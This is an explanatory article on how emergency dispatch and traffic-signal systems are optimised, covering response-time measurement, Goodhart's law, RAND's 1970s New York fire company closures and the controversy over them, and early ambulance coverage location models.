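# Optimisation in emergency dispatch and traffic control: the chosen metrics and what they leave out

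## How dispatch and signal systems decide, and what they are told to maximise

Emergency dispatch means taking calls for help and sending fire engines, ambulances or police cars. Traffic signal control means dividing time at a junction between streams of road users who cannot all cross at once. Both make some people wait. New York City's fire department responds to more than 1.6 million medical emergencies a year, according to the city's *Mayor's Management Report*, and an ambulance on its way to one address is unavailable to any other.

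Since the 1950s researchers and public authorities have treated this rationing as an optimisation problem. They need an *objective*, the quantity that a model, a program or an organisation is set to maximise or minimise, such as average travel time or total delay to vehicles. They usually add *constraints*, which are conditions that a solution must meet regardless of its effect on the objective, such as keeping at least one fire engine in every district. Optimising means picking the arrangement that scores best on the objective from all those that satisfy the constraints, so anything left out of both does not affect the choice.

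### One call, from ring to arrival

The New York City Independent Budget Office's *Trends From a Decade* (2026) describes how the city handles medical 911 calls. A police employee takes the address and transfers the caller to a medical dispatcher at the fire department. The dispatcher asks scripted questions and records a call type, such as "Cardiac" or "Trauma", which a program uses to place the call in one of eight segments, from most to least severe. Sorting callers by urgency to decide what response each gets is called *triage*. Segment 1 calls, which include cardiac arrest and choking, get two ambulances, one with paramedics and one with less highly trained technicians. Fire crews with medical training also go to the most serious incidents. Calls in segments 4 to 8 get only technicians, and dispatchers process them after more serious calls.

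Once a vehicle has the job, its crew must get moving (*turnout*) and then drive. *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (2026), published by MHCLG, the ministry responsible for fire services, reports these stages separately for England. In the year to March 2026, the first engine took an average of 9 minutes 25 seconds to reach a primary fire, the more serious kind. Call handling took 1:26, turnout 1:33 and driving 6:25. Driving is two-thirds of the total, which helps explain why so much modelling concerns the position of stations. Turnout averaged 1:09 in urban authorities but 2:28 in the most rural ones, where more firefighters are on call and must first get to the station. A model that uses only the distance from station to fire misses this difference.

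Answering the phone is the quickest part of handling an emergency call. *National Ambulance Data Full Data to March 2026* (2026), from the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives (AACE), reports that English ambulance services answered 999 calls in just over three seconds on average in the year to March 2026. Questioning the caller takes longer, and New York's Independent Budget Office put all call processing for the most serious cases at 2 minutes 36 seconds in fiscal 2024.

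### Where the clock starts and stops

*Response time* is the time from an emergency call to the arrival of help, but services differ on when to start and stop the clock. DC Fire and EMS's *Measuring Response Time* explains that the department starts the clock at dispatch because a separate agency answers Washington's 911 calls. The City of Boulder's *Fire Department Emergency Response Time* describes a "hello to hello" clock. NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026) sets different clocks for different categories of patient, of which Category 1 is the most urgent.

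| Clock | Starts | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| New York, end to end | Caller dials 911 | First unit arrives |
| New York, dispatch and travel | Call enters the dispatch system | First unit arrives |
| Washington, fire department | Dispatch | Vehicle reaches the location |
| Boulder, fire department | Dispatcher says "hello" | Firefighter is in front of the caller |
| England, fire | Control room receives the call | First vehicle arrives |
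| England, ambulance, Category 1 | Earliest of: coding of the call, assignment of a vehicle, 30 seconds after connection | First approved responder comes within 200 metres or reports arrival |
| England, ambulance, Categories 2 to 4, when an emergency vehicle carries the patient | As above, but 240 seconds after connection | First vehicle of the type that carries the patient arrives |

These choices change the published figure by minutes. In fiscal 2025, New York's ambulances took an average of 11:21 to reach life-threatening emergencies, measured end to end, or 8:49 counting only dispatch and travel. The city sets a target of 6:55 for the shorter measure and none for the longer, so saving a minute in call processing does not help the department meet its target. FireRescue1's *NYC ambulance response times hit record high amid EMS staffing shortage* (2026) gave a figure of 13:09, up from 9:34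 in 2021. That 2021 value matches the end-to-end series for ambulances, so the new figure should not be compared with the 6:55 target.

Response times are harder to measure when a call becomes more urgent, as when a caller rings back to say the patient has got worse and the dispatcher raises the priority. For these calls, New York publishes averages from two starting points. In fiscal 2025, the combined average for ambulances and fire companies was 7 minutes 45 seconds from the original call's entry for dispatch, and 6 minutes 46 seconds from the first indication of a threat to life. NHS England generally restarts the clock when a clinician's reassessment or a later call puts the patient in a higher category. There is a case for this, since a crew can hardly be late for an emergency that nobody had yet recognised. But a patient whose condition the first call handler underrated has still waited,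 and the official figure omits those minutes, which are a *hidden wait*.

A service can also send whatever will arrive soonest. This is called *stopping the clock* when it ends the measured response time, whether or not it meets the patient's need. Under the English rules, a trained volunteer with a defibrillator and oxygen stops the clock for Category 1. That is reasonable for a cardiac arrest, because the patient urgently needs the defibrillator. But a stroke patient needs to get to a hospital, and a paramedic in an ordinary car cannot take them there. So for Categories 2 to 4, if the patient needs emergency transport, the clock stops only when the right type of vehicle arrives. The stated purpose of this rule is to prevent services from sending a lone responder "simply to stop the response time clock".

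### Three decisions that a model can optimise

Planners decide where to base vehicles, in fire stations that stand for decades or at waiting points that change through the day. Call handlers decide how urgent each call is. Dispatchers decide which vehicle to send, usually with a computer's recommendation.

*A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues, 2020) shows that basing vehicles and sending them to calls have the same mathematical form. In both, the aim is to find the decision that maximises a reward, given a forecast of where and when incidents will occur. The decision is a set of locations for basing and a matching of vehicles to calls for sending. The reward might be coverage or expected response time, and it is "chosen by the decision-maker" rather than supplied by the method.

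Sending the nearest ambulance can conflict with minimising response time over the whole day. Suppose a man has sprained his ankle, and one ambulance is four minutes away and another is six. The nearer one is also the only cover for a large housing estate. Sending the farther one makes the man wait two minutes longer but keeps the estate covered, and a program that minimises expected response time over the day may well choose it. First responders whom Pettet and others consulted objected that the nearest vehicle must go, particularly when nobody can tell from the call how serious it is. The researchers accepted this as a constraint and optimised only where idle vehicles wait between incidents. A constraint can never improve the best attainable score on the objective; people impose one because they care about something the objective leaves out.

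In England, a call handler who places a patient one urgency category lower can add far more waiting time than a dispatcher who sends the second-nearest ambulance. Category 1 is for immediate threats to life such as cardiac arrest, and Category 2 includes possible heart attacks and strokes. In May 2025 the average response time was 7 minutes 51 seconds for Category 1 and 27 minutes 54 seconds for Category 2, according to Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* (2025). Grading every patient high would not solve this, because it would take ambulances away from the patients who most need them.

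### How a signal shares out green time

A traffic signal repeats a cycle, giving green in turn to groups of movements that do not conflict. If a 90-second cycle serves a main road and a side road and loses 10 seconds to changeovers, 80 seconds of green remain. If the main road carries three times the traffic per lane, a proportional rule gives it 60 seconds and the side road 20. A driver who reaches the side road's stop line just as the green ends then waits 70 seconds. A longer cycle loses a smaller share of its time to changeovers but makes that driver wait longer. Engineers have used formulas for this balance since 1958, commonly with vehicle delay as the objective, and *adaptive signal control* recalculates the timings from live detector data. If the objective counts vehicles, a bus with fifty passengers counts the same as a car with one, and the timings account for pedestrians only through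 constraints such as a minimum crossing time.

### Averages, thresholds and tails

Ten invented response times, in minutes, show how much the choice of summary matters: 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 18, 24. Their average is 8, and eight of the ten meet a *threshold* of eight minutes. *Coverage* is a similar measure, the share of calls or residents that vehicles can reach within a fixed time. The *90th centile*, the time within which nine in ten responses arrive, is 18 minutes. The two slow responses are the *tail*.

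Suppose a manager moves vehicles from the outskirts to the centre, which makes each of the eight quick responses a minute quicker and each of the two slow ones three minutes slower. Or suppose the vehicles stay where they are, but the slowest response takes an hour.

| Measure | Original ten | Vehicles moved to the centre | Slowest call takes 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.0 | 7.8 | 11.6 |
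| Median (middle value) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Share within eight minutes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90th centile | 18 | 21 | 18 |
| Slowest | 24 | 27 | 60 |

A program that minimises the average would move the vehicles, making the people who already waited longest wait even longer. Neither change affects the threshold measure. The 90th centile reflects the move but not the hour-long wait, because it does not measure how long the slowest tenth of calls take. None of these figures shows where the slow calls came from, so *equity*, how evenly service is spread over places or groups, needs its own measure.

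Real services show the same gaps. In May 2025, the average Category 2 response time was just under 28 minutes, but the 90th centile was 57 minutes. In the United States, engines reached about half of structure fires in under five minutes, while the 90th centile was close to eleven minutes, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Structure Fire Response Times* (2006). Atlanta used to publish median times for its fire department. A 2010 audit put the 90th centile of turnout time at 187 seconds, and the trade magazine *Fire Fighting in Canada* observed that the medians had hidden the size of the problem.

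MHCLG excludes fire responses of more than an hour before calculating the average, so that errors and exceptional incidents don't skew it. This also excludes any genuine waits of that length. England's national ambulance centiles are approximations because NHS England takes a weighted average of each service's centile, which may differ from the centile of all calls pooled together.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

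People want an ambulance to save the patient and a fire engine to keep the fire small. Minutes are easier to record, so response time serves as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome people care about. How good a proxy it is depends on the emergency. In cardiac arrest, response time is closely linked to survival. The Independent Budget Office cites an American Heart Association figure of a 10% fall in the chance of survival for each minute without resuscitation and a defibrillator. For fires, MHCLG finds no straightforward relationship between response time and outcome, partly because so much depends on how long the fire burned before anyone noticed. Engines reached English home fires with casualties or rescues sooner (7 minutes 57 seconds on average) than other home fires (8 minutes 16 seconds), probably because crews respond faster when the caller reports a life at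 risk.

Even a good proxy can fail once somebody uses it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart drew this lesson from British attempts to curb inflation with targets for the money supply. He wrote that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes" (quoted in Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on AI, repeats the popular version of *Goodhart's law*, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". Bevan and Hamblin explain that the old relationship between target and outcome breaks because the people who generate the data change their behaviour.

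A measure can also stop tracking its goal through selection alone, without any change in behaviour. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a true goal *G*, a measure *M*, and the discrepancy between them, *ξ = M − G*. Suppose a service ranks a hundred proposals by how many minutes each would take off its recorded response time. Some would save the patient time, but others, such as sending a car that cannot carry anyone, may only reduce the recorded time, so their whole gain is *ξ*. The more strictly the service selects on *M*, the greater the risk that the top proposal ranks first because of *ξ*.

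The damage from optimising a proxy depends on how extreme the discrepancies between proxy and goal can be compared with the real gains. *Take Goodhart Seriously* separates a weak form, in which pushing the proxy further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form, in which the proxy and goal are no longer correlated but the goal keeps improving. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to check outcomes, but it does not prove that any particular target has failed.

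Two kinds of optimiser come under this pressure. A program searches through bases, vehicles or signal timings and returns the best-scoring option. It can alter only the variables its designers gave it, so a basing program might leave a village without cover but could not relabel the village's calls. An organisation optimises when its managers work under a target with their jobs or reputations at stake. They can hire staff and buy vehicles, but they can also change a call's category after the event or start the clock late, as Bevan and Hamblin report of some English services under the eight-minute ambulance target. A designer can correct the program by rewriting its objective or adding a constraint. Correcting the organisation also takes an *audit* by a body independent of those who run the system, because the people under the target keep the records.

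## New York closes fire companies by predicted travel time, 1968–1976

Fire alarms in New York City rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968. Some fire companies were going out more than 8,000 times a year, almost once an hour. A company is a vehicle and its crew. Engine companies put water on the fire, while ladder companies rescue people and ventilate the building. Mayor John Lindsay's administration turned to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had grown out of wartime research for the Air Force. The resulting New York City-RAND Institute worked on the fire department's problems from January 1968 until September 1975. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) describes this work partly from first-hand experience, since Peter Kolesar was on the team.

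The department had already tried adding companies. In July 1967 it put a new one, Engine 85, in the South Bronx firehouse of Engine 82, expecting to halve that company's workload. In 1968 Engine 82 was still the busiest company in the city, and Engine 85 was the second busiest. RAND attributed this to the dispatching rules, in an explanation Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe quotes in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*. Dispatchers sent three engines and two ladders to an alarm if they could, but as few as one of each when companies were scarce. The new engine mostly joined responses that would otherwise have had fewer than three engines, often to rubbish fires and false alarms.

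In busy districts, alarms often got fewer fire companies than they were supposed to. Ignall, Kolesar and Walker (1978), in *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models*, found that if ladder companies are free a fraction *a* of the time, an alarm that should get two ladders gets both with a probability of about *a*². In one simulation of the South Bronx, ladders were free 67% of the time and 41% of alarms got both, close to the formula's 44%.

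### The square-root law

After days of working out the effects of one proposal after another, Kolesar wondered why no general law covered them. Edward Blum, who led the project, replied that there was one, because "distance is the square root of area". If *N* free companies are spread evenly over a region of area *A*, each serves a patch of size *A/N*. Having four times as many companies cuts each patch to a quarter of its area, which halves both its width and the average run. So *D = k√(A/N)*, where *D* is the average distance from the nearest free company and *k* is a constant that depends on the street pattern and the spread of the firehouses.

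Planners can set *n*, the number of companies stationed in the region, but not *N*, which changes from minute to minute. On average, *b* of the *n* companies are busy, so the planning formula uses *n − b* in place of *N*: *D = k√(A/(n − b))*.

Kolesar and Blum published the law in *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances* (1973). They had derived it for an infinitely large region with evenly spread alarms. The Bronx is not much like that, so the team checked the law against a simulation of the borough's fire operations. The seven runs used between 12 and 31 ladder companies and between 5 and 30 alarms an hour. When *N* was the number of companies free at the moment of the alarm, distance in a typical run varied with *N* to the power −0.501, almost exactly an inverse square root. When *N* was the long-run average number of free ladders in the South Bronx, the best fit was −0.622.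 Ignall and colleagues considered this close enough to −0.5, and for rough planning it probably was. But when nearly every company is out, the next one sent must travel very far, and those moments don't show in an average number of free companies. The law therefore tends to understate how much a closure increases travel distance in a busy district.

Turning distance into time took a field experiment, because nobody in the department knew how fast its vehicles travelled. In the summer of 1971 fifteen units timed more than 2,000 runs from their firehouses with stopwatches. Green and Kolesar recall that the firefighters' union resisted, and that some of the watches ended up thrown against firehouse walls. Kolesar, Walker and Hausner (1975), in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*, explained the results with simple physics. On a short run the driver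 speeds up for half the way and slows down for the other half, never reaching cruising speed, so time grows with the square root of distance. On a longer run the extra distance passes at cruising speed. In minutes and miles, the fitted formula is:

- *T = 2.88√D* for runs of up to 0.88 miles
- *T = 1.35 + 1.53D* for longer runs

Travel time runs from when the vehicle leaves the firehouse to when it reaches the alarm box, the street-corner device from which people reported fires. It excludes call handling and turnout, which come earlier, and the delay between reaching the box and getting water on the fire. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an extract from their 1998 book, put that last delay at two to ten minutes, with longer delays in crowded tenements.

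The sample had gaps that mattered later. It included thirteen ladder companies and two chiefs' cars but no engines, because no engine had an odometer that read tenths of a mile. Nine of the fifteen units were in Manhattan and only two in the Bronx. The team left out the busiest companies to spare them the paperwork. Even so, ISO, which rates local fire protection for insurers, still uses RAND's travel-time equation, according to MTAS's *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus*.

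Suppose a region of 16 square miles has nine companies and *k* is 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration. If all nine are free, the average distance is 0.6 × √(16/9), or 0.8 miles. If five are usually busy, only four are free and the distance is 1.2 miles. If the city then closes one company, the number of alarms stays the same, so five of the remaining eight are still usually busy.

| | All companies free | Five usually busy |
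|---|---|---|
| Free companies, before and after | 9, then 8 | 4, then 3 |
| Average distance, before and after | 0.80, then 0.85 miles | 1.20, then 1.39 miles |
| Increase in distance | 6% | 15% |
| Approximate travel time, before and after | 2:35, then 2:39 | 3:11, then 3:28 |

The percentage increases in distance would be the same for any value of *k*. The same closure adds 5 seconds to travel time in the quiet region and 17 in the busy one, so a planner who applied the formula with accurate figures for *b* would see that closures cause longer delays in busy districts.

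### Balancing regions of similar hazard

Planners needed a rule as well as predicted travel times to choose which company to close. Thomson (2012), in *Fire Department Performance Management*, quotes the rule from a 1975 article by the RAND team. The planners looked for areas with "favorable response times", where service after the loss of a company would remain "as good as or better than other regions of the same hazard". Wallace and Wallace list seven hazard classes, from valuable commercial districts through dense, dangerous housing to streets of one- and two-storey frame houses.

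The objective was thus something close to equity, measured as equal average travel times among regions whose buildings posed a similar danger, rather than the lowest average travel time for the whole city. The travel-time formula accounted for how often those buildings caught fire only through *b*, the number of companies out on calls.

In a hypothetical example, a busy district has five times as many alarms as a quiet one in the same hazard class, and *k* is again 0.6.

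| | Busy district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Area (square miles) | 4 | 16 |
| Companies stationed | 9 | 8 |
| Companies usually busy | 5 | 1 |
| Average distance now (miles) | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Average distance after one company moves to the quiet district (miles) | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The move halves the gap between the districts, so it counts as an improvement under the balancing rule. But because most alarms come from the busy district, the average distance over all alarms rises from 0.65 to 0.72 miles. A planner minimising the citywide average would not have moved the company.

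Kenneth Rider, another member of the team, let managers make this choice. His *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1976) describes a program with an adjustable trade-off parameter. At one end of the parameter's range, the program minimises citywide travel time, and at the other it equalises average travel times across regions. Models that maximise coverage instead appear mainly in the history of ambulance services.

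From 1975 a second program, the firehouse-siting model, helped planners choose which company to close once they had settled on a region. For each candidate, it estimated what the average travel time would be if that company closed, and the best candidate was the one whose closure left the lowest average. In both steps, managers decided how to use the program's predictions.

Equalising travel times tends to take companies from places with many fires, because earlier administrations put them there. Thomson found the same pattern decades later. Of 26 companies that New York closed in 2003 or proposed closing in 2011, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. Those areas also had the shortest response times, so they seemed best able to lose a company.

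### What the city closed

In November 1972 the department disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. It also introduced "adaptive response" in districts with many fires, sending fewer companies at first to alarms that were probably minor. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the team's own account, credits the changes with savings of more than $5 million a year, lighter workloads and a "more equitable distribution" of companies. The savings were a little over 1% of the $375 million operating budget.

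By 1974 the city was in a severe budget crisis and the mayor's office was explicitly asking for closures. Green and Kolesar say that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. Thomson, following the Wallaces, counts 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. Wolfe counts 28 disbanded between 1965 and 1977, excluding special units such as fireboats. The totals depend largely on whether a move counts as a closure and on how one treats "second sections", the extra companies the department had placed in busy firehouses from 1967.

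In Wolfe's count by borough, which begins in 1965 and so includes the years of expansion, the Bronx fared better than Manhattan. The Bronx gained ten companies and lost five, while Manhattan gained two and lost nine. The department created twelve second sections between 1967 and 1970, six of them in the Bronx, and disbanded or moved ten of the twelve in 1972 and 1974. Some of these changes were small. Ladder 27-2 became Ladder 58 at the same address, and Engine 85 moved four blocks. Wolfe accepts that seven of the twelve companies discussed in Flood's book closed outright, three of them in the Bronx.

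The firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods sued. The best account of how officials made the decisions is testimony in a 1974 case, *Towns v. Beame*. Officials first looked for companies that had others nearby, then calculated response times for the companies that would remain. To compensate for the cuts, they kept six-person crews in 32 companies in poor neighbourhoods, while crews in the rest of the city had five, and assigned five extra squads to areas that had lost companies. Green and Kolesar say the analysis helped the city defeat the lawsuits.

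The RAND team had wanted to match staffing to the daily pattern of alarms instead. Alarms peaked in the evening, and the units in the stopwatch experiment made more than five times as many runs between 8 and 10 p.m. as between 6 and 8 a.m., yet the same number of companies was on duty at all hours. The team drew up several staffing plans, but union opposition defeated them all. Closing a company therefore removed it at the evening peak as well as at dawn. According to Thomson, the department also cut engine crews from five to four and ladder crews from six to five in 1975. Those cuts make the effects of the closures harder to measure.

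### Testing the proxy after the fact

The modellers knew from the start that travel time was a proxy. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discussed using "internal" measures of performance, such as response time and the availability of companies, in place of "global" ones, such as deaths, injuries and damage. Deaths are hard to use in a simulation because they are rare. By 1975 the team presumed that shorter response times would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown" (quoted in Thomson).

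In a memo of 1972 or 1973, Edward Ignall proposed comparing fire damage with the distance that companies had travelled. He listed the obstacles: the department had no recorded response times and no good measure of a fire's size when help arrived, and some fires had burned for a long time before anyone noticed. Wallace and Wallace treat the memo as proof that the staff knew their work was unethical and bad science, but it reads more naturally as a research proposal, and the research followed.

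RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) used records of 115,000 fires in New York buildings between 1968 and 1970. It classed a fire as serious if more than 15% of the building's contents were destroyed. An estimated 3% to 7% of fires were already serious when the dispatcher sent the first company. The share of fires that were serious on arrival rose with distance in nine of the ten cases examined. In frame and other non-fireproof buildings, it typically rose by about 5% for each extra mile.

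So the proxy pointed in the right direction, but the effect was probably small. In the worked example, a closure in the busy region adds 0.19 miles. If the 5% is a relative increase, the closure adds about one serious fire for every hundred that would have occurred anyway. If it means percentage points, the closure adds about nine serious fires for every thousand fires of any kind, which is a good deal worse.

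Both readings leave out some effects of a closure. The study related damage to the distance of the first company to arrive. A tenement fire may need several companies, and when most of a district's companies are already out, the second and third engines may come from far away. The study's data also predate the closures, and its results appeared after the main rounds of cuts.

### The charge that the models burned the Bronx

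Deborah and Rodrick Wallace have made the most sustained case against the closures. They argue that RAND's staff, by choosing internal measures, reached the opposite conclusion from the one global measures would have supported. The neighbourhoods with the most fires had the most companies because they needed them, but balancing travel times made these neighbourhoods appear to have too many. The two invented districts show that this criticism of the rule is sound. The Wallaces also object to the hazard classes, which grouped Riverdale in the Bronx with East Flatbush in Brooklyn and Astoria in Queens, despite their different housing and population densities.

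Some of their technical complaints are weaker. They object that RAND at first assumed a speed of 20 miles an hour without data, but the average measured in the experiment was 18.3. They write that RAND did not bother to analyse fire records, but Green and Kolesar describe months spent cleaning five years of computerised alarm data. They are right that the sample of fifteen timed units was lopsided, but their placement of eleven in Lower Manhattan and none in the Bronx does not match the published experiment. They also say that RAND validated its analytic models only against another model. Ignall and colleagues did take the accuracy of their simulation as already established, but Kolesar and Blum also used empirical measurements.

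The Wallaces' largest claim is that the cuts set off an epidemic of building fires, in which each burned-out building made its neighbours more likely to burn or be abandoned by their owners, and that this served a policy of clearing poor neighbourhoods. They point to Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, who used RAND's fire data in a January 1970 memo recommending "benign neglect". They also point to Roger Starr, the city's housing administrator, who proposed "planned shrinkage", which meant withdrawing services from declining neighbourhoods so that people would leave faster. The documents show that powerful people held these views, but they are much weaker evidence of why the fire department closed particular companies. Moynihan wrote of neglecting "the issue of race", not fire protection, and Starr made his proposal in 1976, after most of the closures.

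The dispute reached the journal *Management Science* in 1980. In *Rand-HUD Fire Models*, the Wallaces questioned the "professional responsibility and competence" of the modellers and of their field. Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues (1980) replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the Wallaces were repeating allegations they had made for more than three years, and had attached them to an article that barely mentioned New York. Those objections do not answer the charge, but the reply also contained figures on deaths, discussed below.

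In their retrospective, Green and Kolesar count the fire project as a success. They concede that "many other considerations, some overtly political" entered into the closures, but say that the models were influential. They do not discuss what happened to the neighbourhoods, beyond noting that critics had portrayed the researchers as Dr. Strangeloves willing to let the city burn.

Joe Flood revived the argument for a general audience in his book *The Fires* (2010). By Wolfe's account, Flood blames John O'Hagan, the fire chief and later commissioner, for using flawed RAND studies to strip poor neighbourhoods of protection, and says O'Hagan wanted to please the mayor and the real estate industry and to punish his opponents in the union. Wolfe, who shares O'Hagan's name and writes about him from personal knowledge, is no more neutral than Kolesar, but she checks Flood's claims against the records.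 Flood wrote that one Bronx census tract had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. The census shows 836 *housing units* in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980. Wolfe also objects that Flood cites no internal document explaining any closure, and that he supports his claims about O'Hagan's motives only with speculation and quotations, many of them anonymous.

RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) states that recent changes in the number and location of companies "were based partially on this analysis". Wolfe therefore understates RAND's role when she separates it from the decisions, even though RAND may not have been "in the room". The court testimony and the modellers' own accounts contradict the Wallaces' claim that the resource-allocation model was the "sole basis" for the 1972 and 1974 cuts.

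Political influence is harder to establish. Wolfe cites Engine 267 in Queens, which closed on schedule in 1972 despite a state assemblyman's protest. Engine 89 in the Bronx closed on 2 July 1975 and reopened 17 days later. The Wallaces say that the companies that reopened were mainly in racially integrated areas with the means to fight the closures, and that no company closed in 1972 or 1974 reopened. If so, politics had more influence on which closures lasted than on which ones the planners first proposed.

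### How much of the loss the model explains

Fires were increasing long before the first closure. Alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, and civilian fire deaths rose from 196 in 1965 to 310 in 1970, while the department was adding companies and firefighters. The square-root law therefore did not cause that increase.

The department's annual reports, which Wolfe reproduces, also show where the later increase occurred.

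| Fires in Bronx buildings | 1969 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied buildings | 9,052 | 9,383 |
| Vacant buildings | 1,885 | 4,613 |
| Total | 10,937 | 13,996 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the increase in fires was in vacant buildings. Part of that may be due to definition, since the 1976 figure includes deteriorating buildings that were only partly vacant, but it still suggests that abandonment had a large role. The closures may still have contributed, because a fire that spreads for lack of a second engine can empty a building, which may then burn again. The number of fires in occupied buildings held steady while the Bronx lost about 303,000 residents over the decade, so the risk to those who stayed probably rose.

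Arson is no easier to measure. Flood puts it below 7% of fires in the late 1970s. A fire chief estimated in 1977 that marshals would have identified between 25% and 40% of fires in buildings as deliberate if they had investigated every one. Neither figure shows how many of those fires landlords set for insurance money.

The evidence on deaths favours the modellers. Wolfe cites their 1980 reply for a rate of 5.4 deaths per thousand building fires in 1972–78, down from 6.1 in 1958–71. The rate also fell with vacant buildings excluded, from 7.6 in 1970, admittedly the worst year, to 6.6 in 1976. That exclusion matters because more fires in empty buildings would lower the rate without making anyone safer. Fires did not become deadlier across the city, but these figures do not show what happened in the neighbourhoods that lost companies, and they do not count homes.

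There is fairly firm evidence that the model influenced which companies the city closed. RAND and the modellers both said it did, and the balancing rule would have favoured cuts in densely covered, fire-prone districts even if every official had acted in good faith. The budget determined how much the city had to save, so without RAND the department would still have had to make cuts by some other rule, perhaps a worse one.

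The evidence linking the closures to the destruction of the Bronx is much weaker. The closures probably made some fires worse, and several closures at once may have mattered more than RAND's small effect per mile suggests. But the districts that lost companies were also losing residents, landlords and firefighters from their remaining crews, so a rise in fires after a closure does not show that the closure caused it. A convincing test would compare these districts with equally poor and fire-prone ones that kept their companies. Neither Wolfe's citywide totals nor the Wallaces' observation that fires increased where the cuts were made provides that comparison.

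## Ambulance coverage models and London's automatic dispatch, 1971–1992

RAND's programs for the New York fire department mostly worked with average travel times. Ambulance modellers in the same years more often set a time or distance limit and counted the people within it, a measure called coverage. According to Jagtenberg's *Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning* (2016), the share of calls that miss such a limit is probably still the most widely used objective in ambulance planning. Coverage is also practical because a planner can write it as a short set of linear equations, which computers of the early 1970s could solve.

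### Covering everyone, or as many as possible

The simplest of these models finds the fewest stations that put everyone within reach. Toregas and colleagues (1971), in *The Location of Emergency Service Facilities*, treated this as a *set covering* problem. The planner divides the region into demand points and lists the sites where a station could go. For each demand point *i*, *Nᵢ* is the set of sites within the chosen distance *S*. The variable *xⱼ* is 1 if the plan puts a station at site *j* and 0 if it does not. The program must then:

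- minimise *Σ xⱼ*, the number of stations
- keep *Σ xⱼ ≥ 1* for every demand point *i*, summing over the sites in *Nᵢ*

Toregas and colleagues solved this by linear programming, which allows fractions of a station. Suppose three sites each cover a different pair of three hamlets. Linear programming puts half a station at each site, for a total of 1.5. The total must be a whole number, so the planner adds a constraint that it be at least 2, and the program then returns two whole stations.

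Set covering gives a farm the same constraint as a city centre, so the answer may cost far more than the authority can spend. Church and ReVelle (1974), in *The Maximal Covering Location Problem*, started from the budget instead. They fixed the number of stations at *p* and looked for the sites that would cover the most people. With *aᵢ* as the population at point *i*, and *yᵢ* equal to 1 if that point has cover, the program must:

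- maximise *Σ aᵢyᵢ*, the number of people covered
- keep *Σ xⱼ ≥ yᵢ* for every demand point *i*, summing over the sites in *Nᵢ*
- keep *Σ xⱼ = p*

In one test network, eight stations covered 90% of the population. Covering the remaining tenth required four more stations, a third of the total.

An obvious shortcut is to choose the site that covers the most people, then the site that adds the most to that, and so on. In 27 test problems, this missed the best answer more than 60% of the time, because an early choice could prove poor once later stations were in place. It never fell more than 10% short of the best coverage, but the test network suited this method because a single station could cover most of its dense centre.

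Church and ReVelle called their objective a "surrogate" and worried about the people it left out. They therefore added a constraint that nobody may be farther from a station than a distance *T*, which is longer than the coverage distance *S*. They tested it by placing five stations among 640 people, with *S* at 10 distance units and *T* at 15.

| Rule for placing five stations | People within 10 | Between 10 and 15 | Beyond 15 |
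|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone within 15 (one of several possible solutions) | 201 | 439 | 0 |
| Everyone within 15, then as many as possible within 10 | 354 | 286 | 0 |
| As many as possible within 10 | 609 | 19 | 12 |

The second row puts 153 more people within the shorter distance than the first, without breaking anyone's guarantee. Choosing between the second and third rows is much harder. Guaranteeing the last twelve people a station within 15 units means that 255 fewer people have one within 10. Those 255 would still have a station within 15, whereas the unconstrained model sets no limit on how far the twelve might be from one.

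### What a threshold ignores

Because *yᵢ* can only be 0 or 1, a person just outside the limit counts the same as a person an hour away. Suppose a town makes 80% of calls, a village makes 20%, and they share one ambulance that is always available. Response time here includes only the drive.

| | Based in town | Based midway |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to the town | 5 | 9 |
| Minutes to the village | 20 | 11 |
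| Coverage within eight minutes | 80% | 0% |
| Mean | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Worst case | 20 | 11 |

A program that maximises coverage or minimises the mean bases the ambulance in town. Only a program that minimises the worst case bases it at the midway point. Researchers have since proposed fairness measures that balance the two places in other ways.

A coverage objective gives the service no credit for cutting the villagers' wait from 20 minutes to 11, or for reaching the town in two minutes instead of five. The choice of base also depends heavily on the threshold the authority sets. With an eleven-minute threshold, the midway base covers everyone and the town base still covers 80%, so the program would move the ambulance even though the roads and patients were the same. Church and ReVelle's constraint can force the same move. If nobody may be more than 15 minutes away, the town base is ruled out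 and the program must choose the midway base, even though it scores zero under the original threshold.

### Ambulances that are already out

Both covering models assume that a station within range always has an ambulance to send. Mark Daskin's expected covering model of 1983, which Jagtenberg restates in full, assumes instead that every ambulance has the same probability *q* of being busy. If *k* ambulances are within range of a place with demand *dᵢ*, at least one is free with probability *1 − qᵏ*, so the expected demand covered is *dᵢ(1 − qᵏ)*. The *k*th ambulance adds *dᵢ(1 − q)qᵏ⁻¹*, which shrinks as *k* grows. The model places a fixed number of ambulances to maximise the total expected demand covered.

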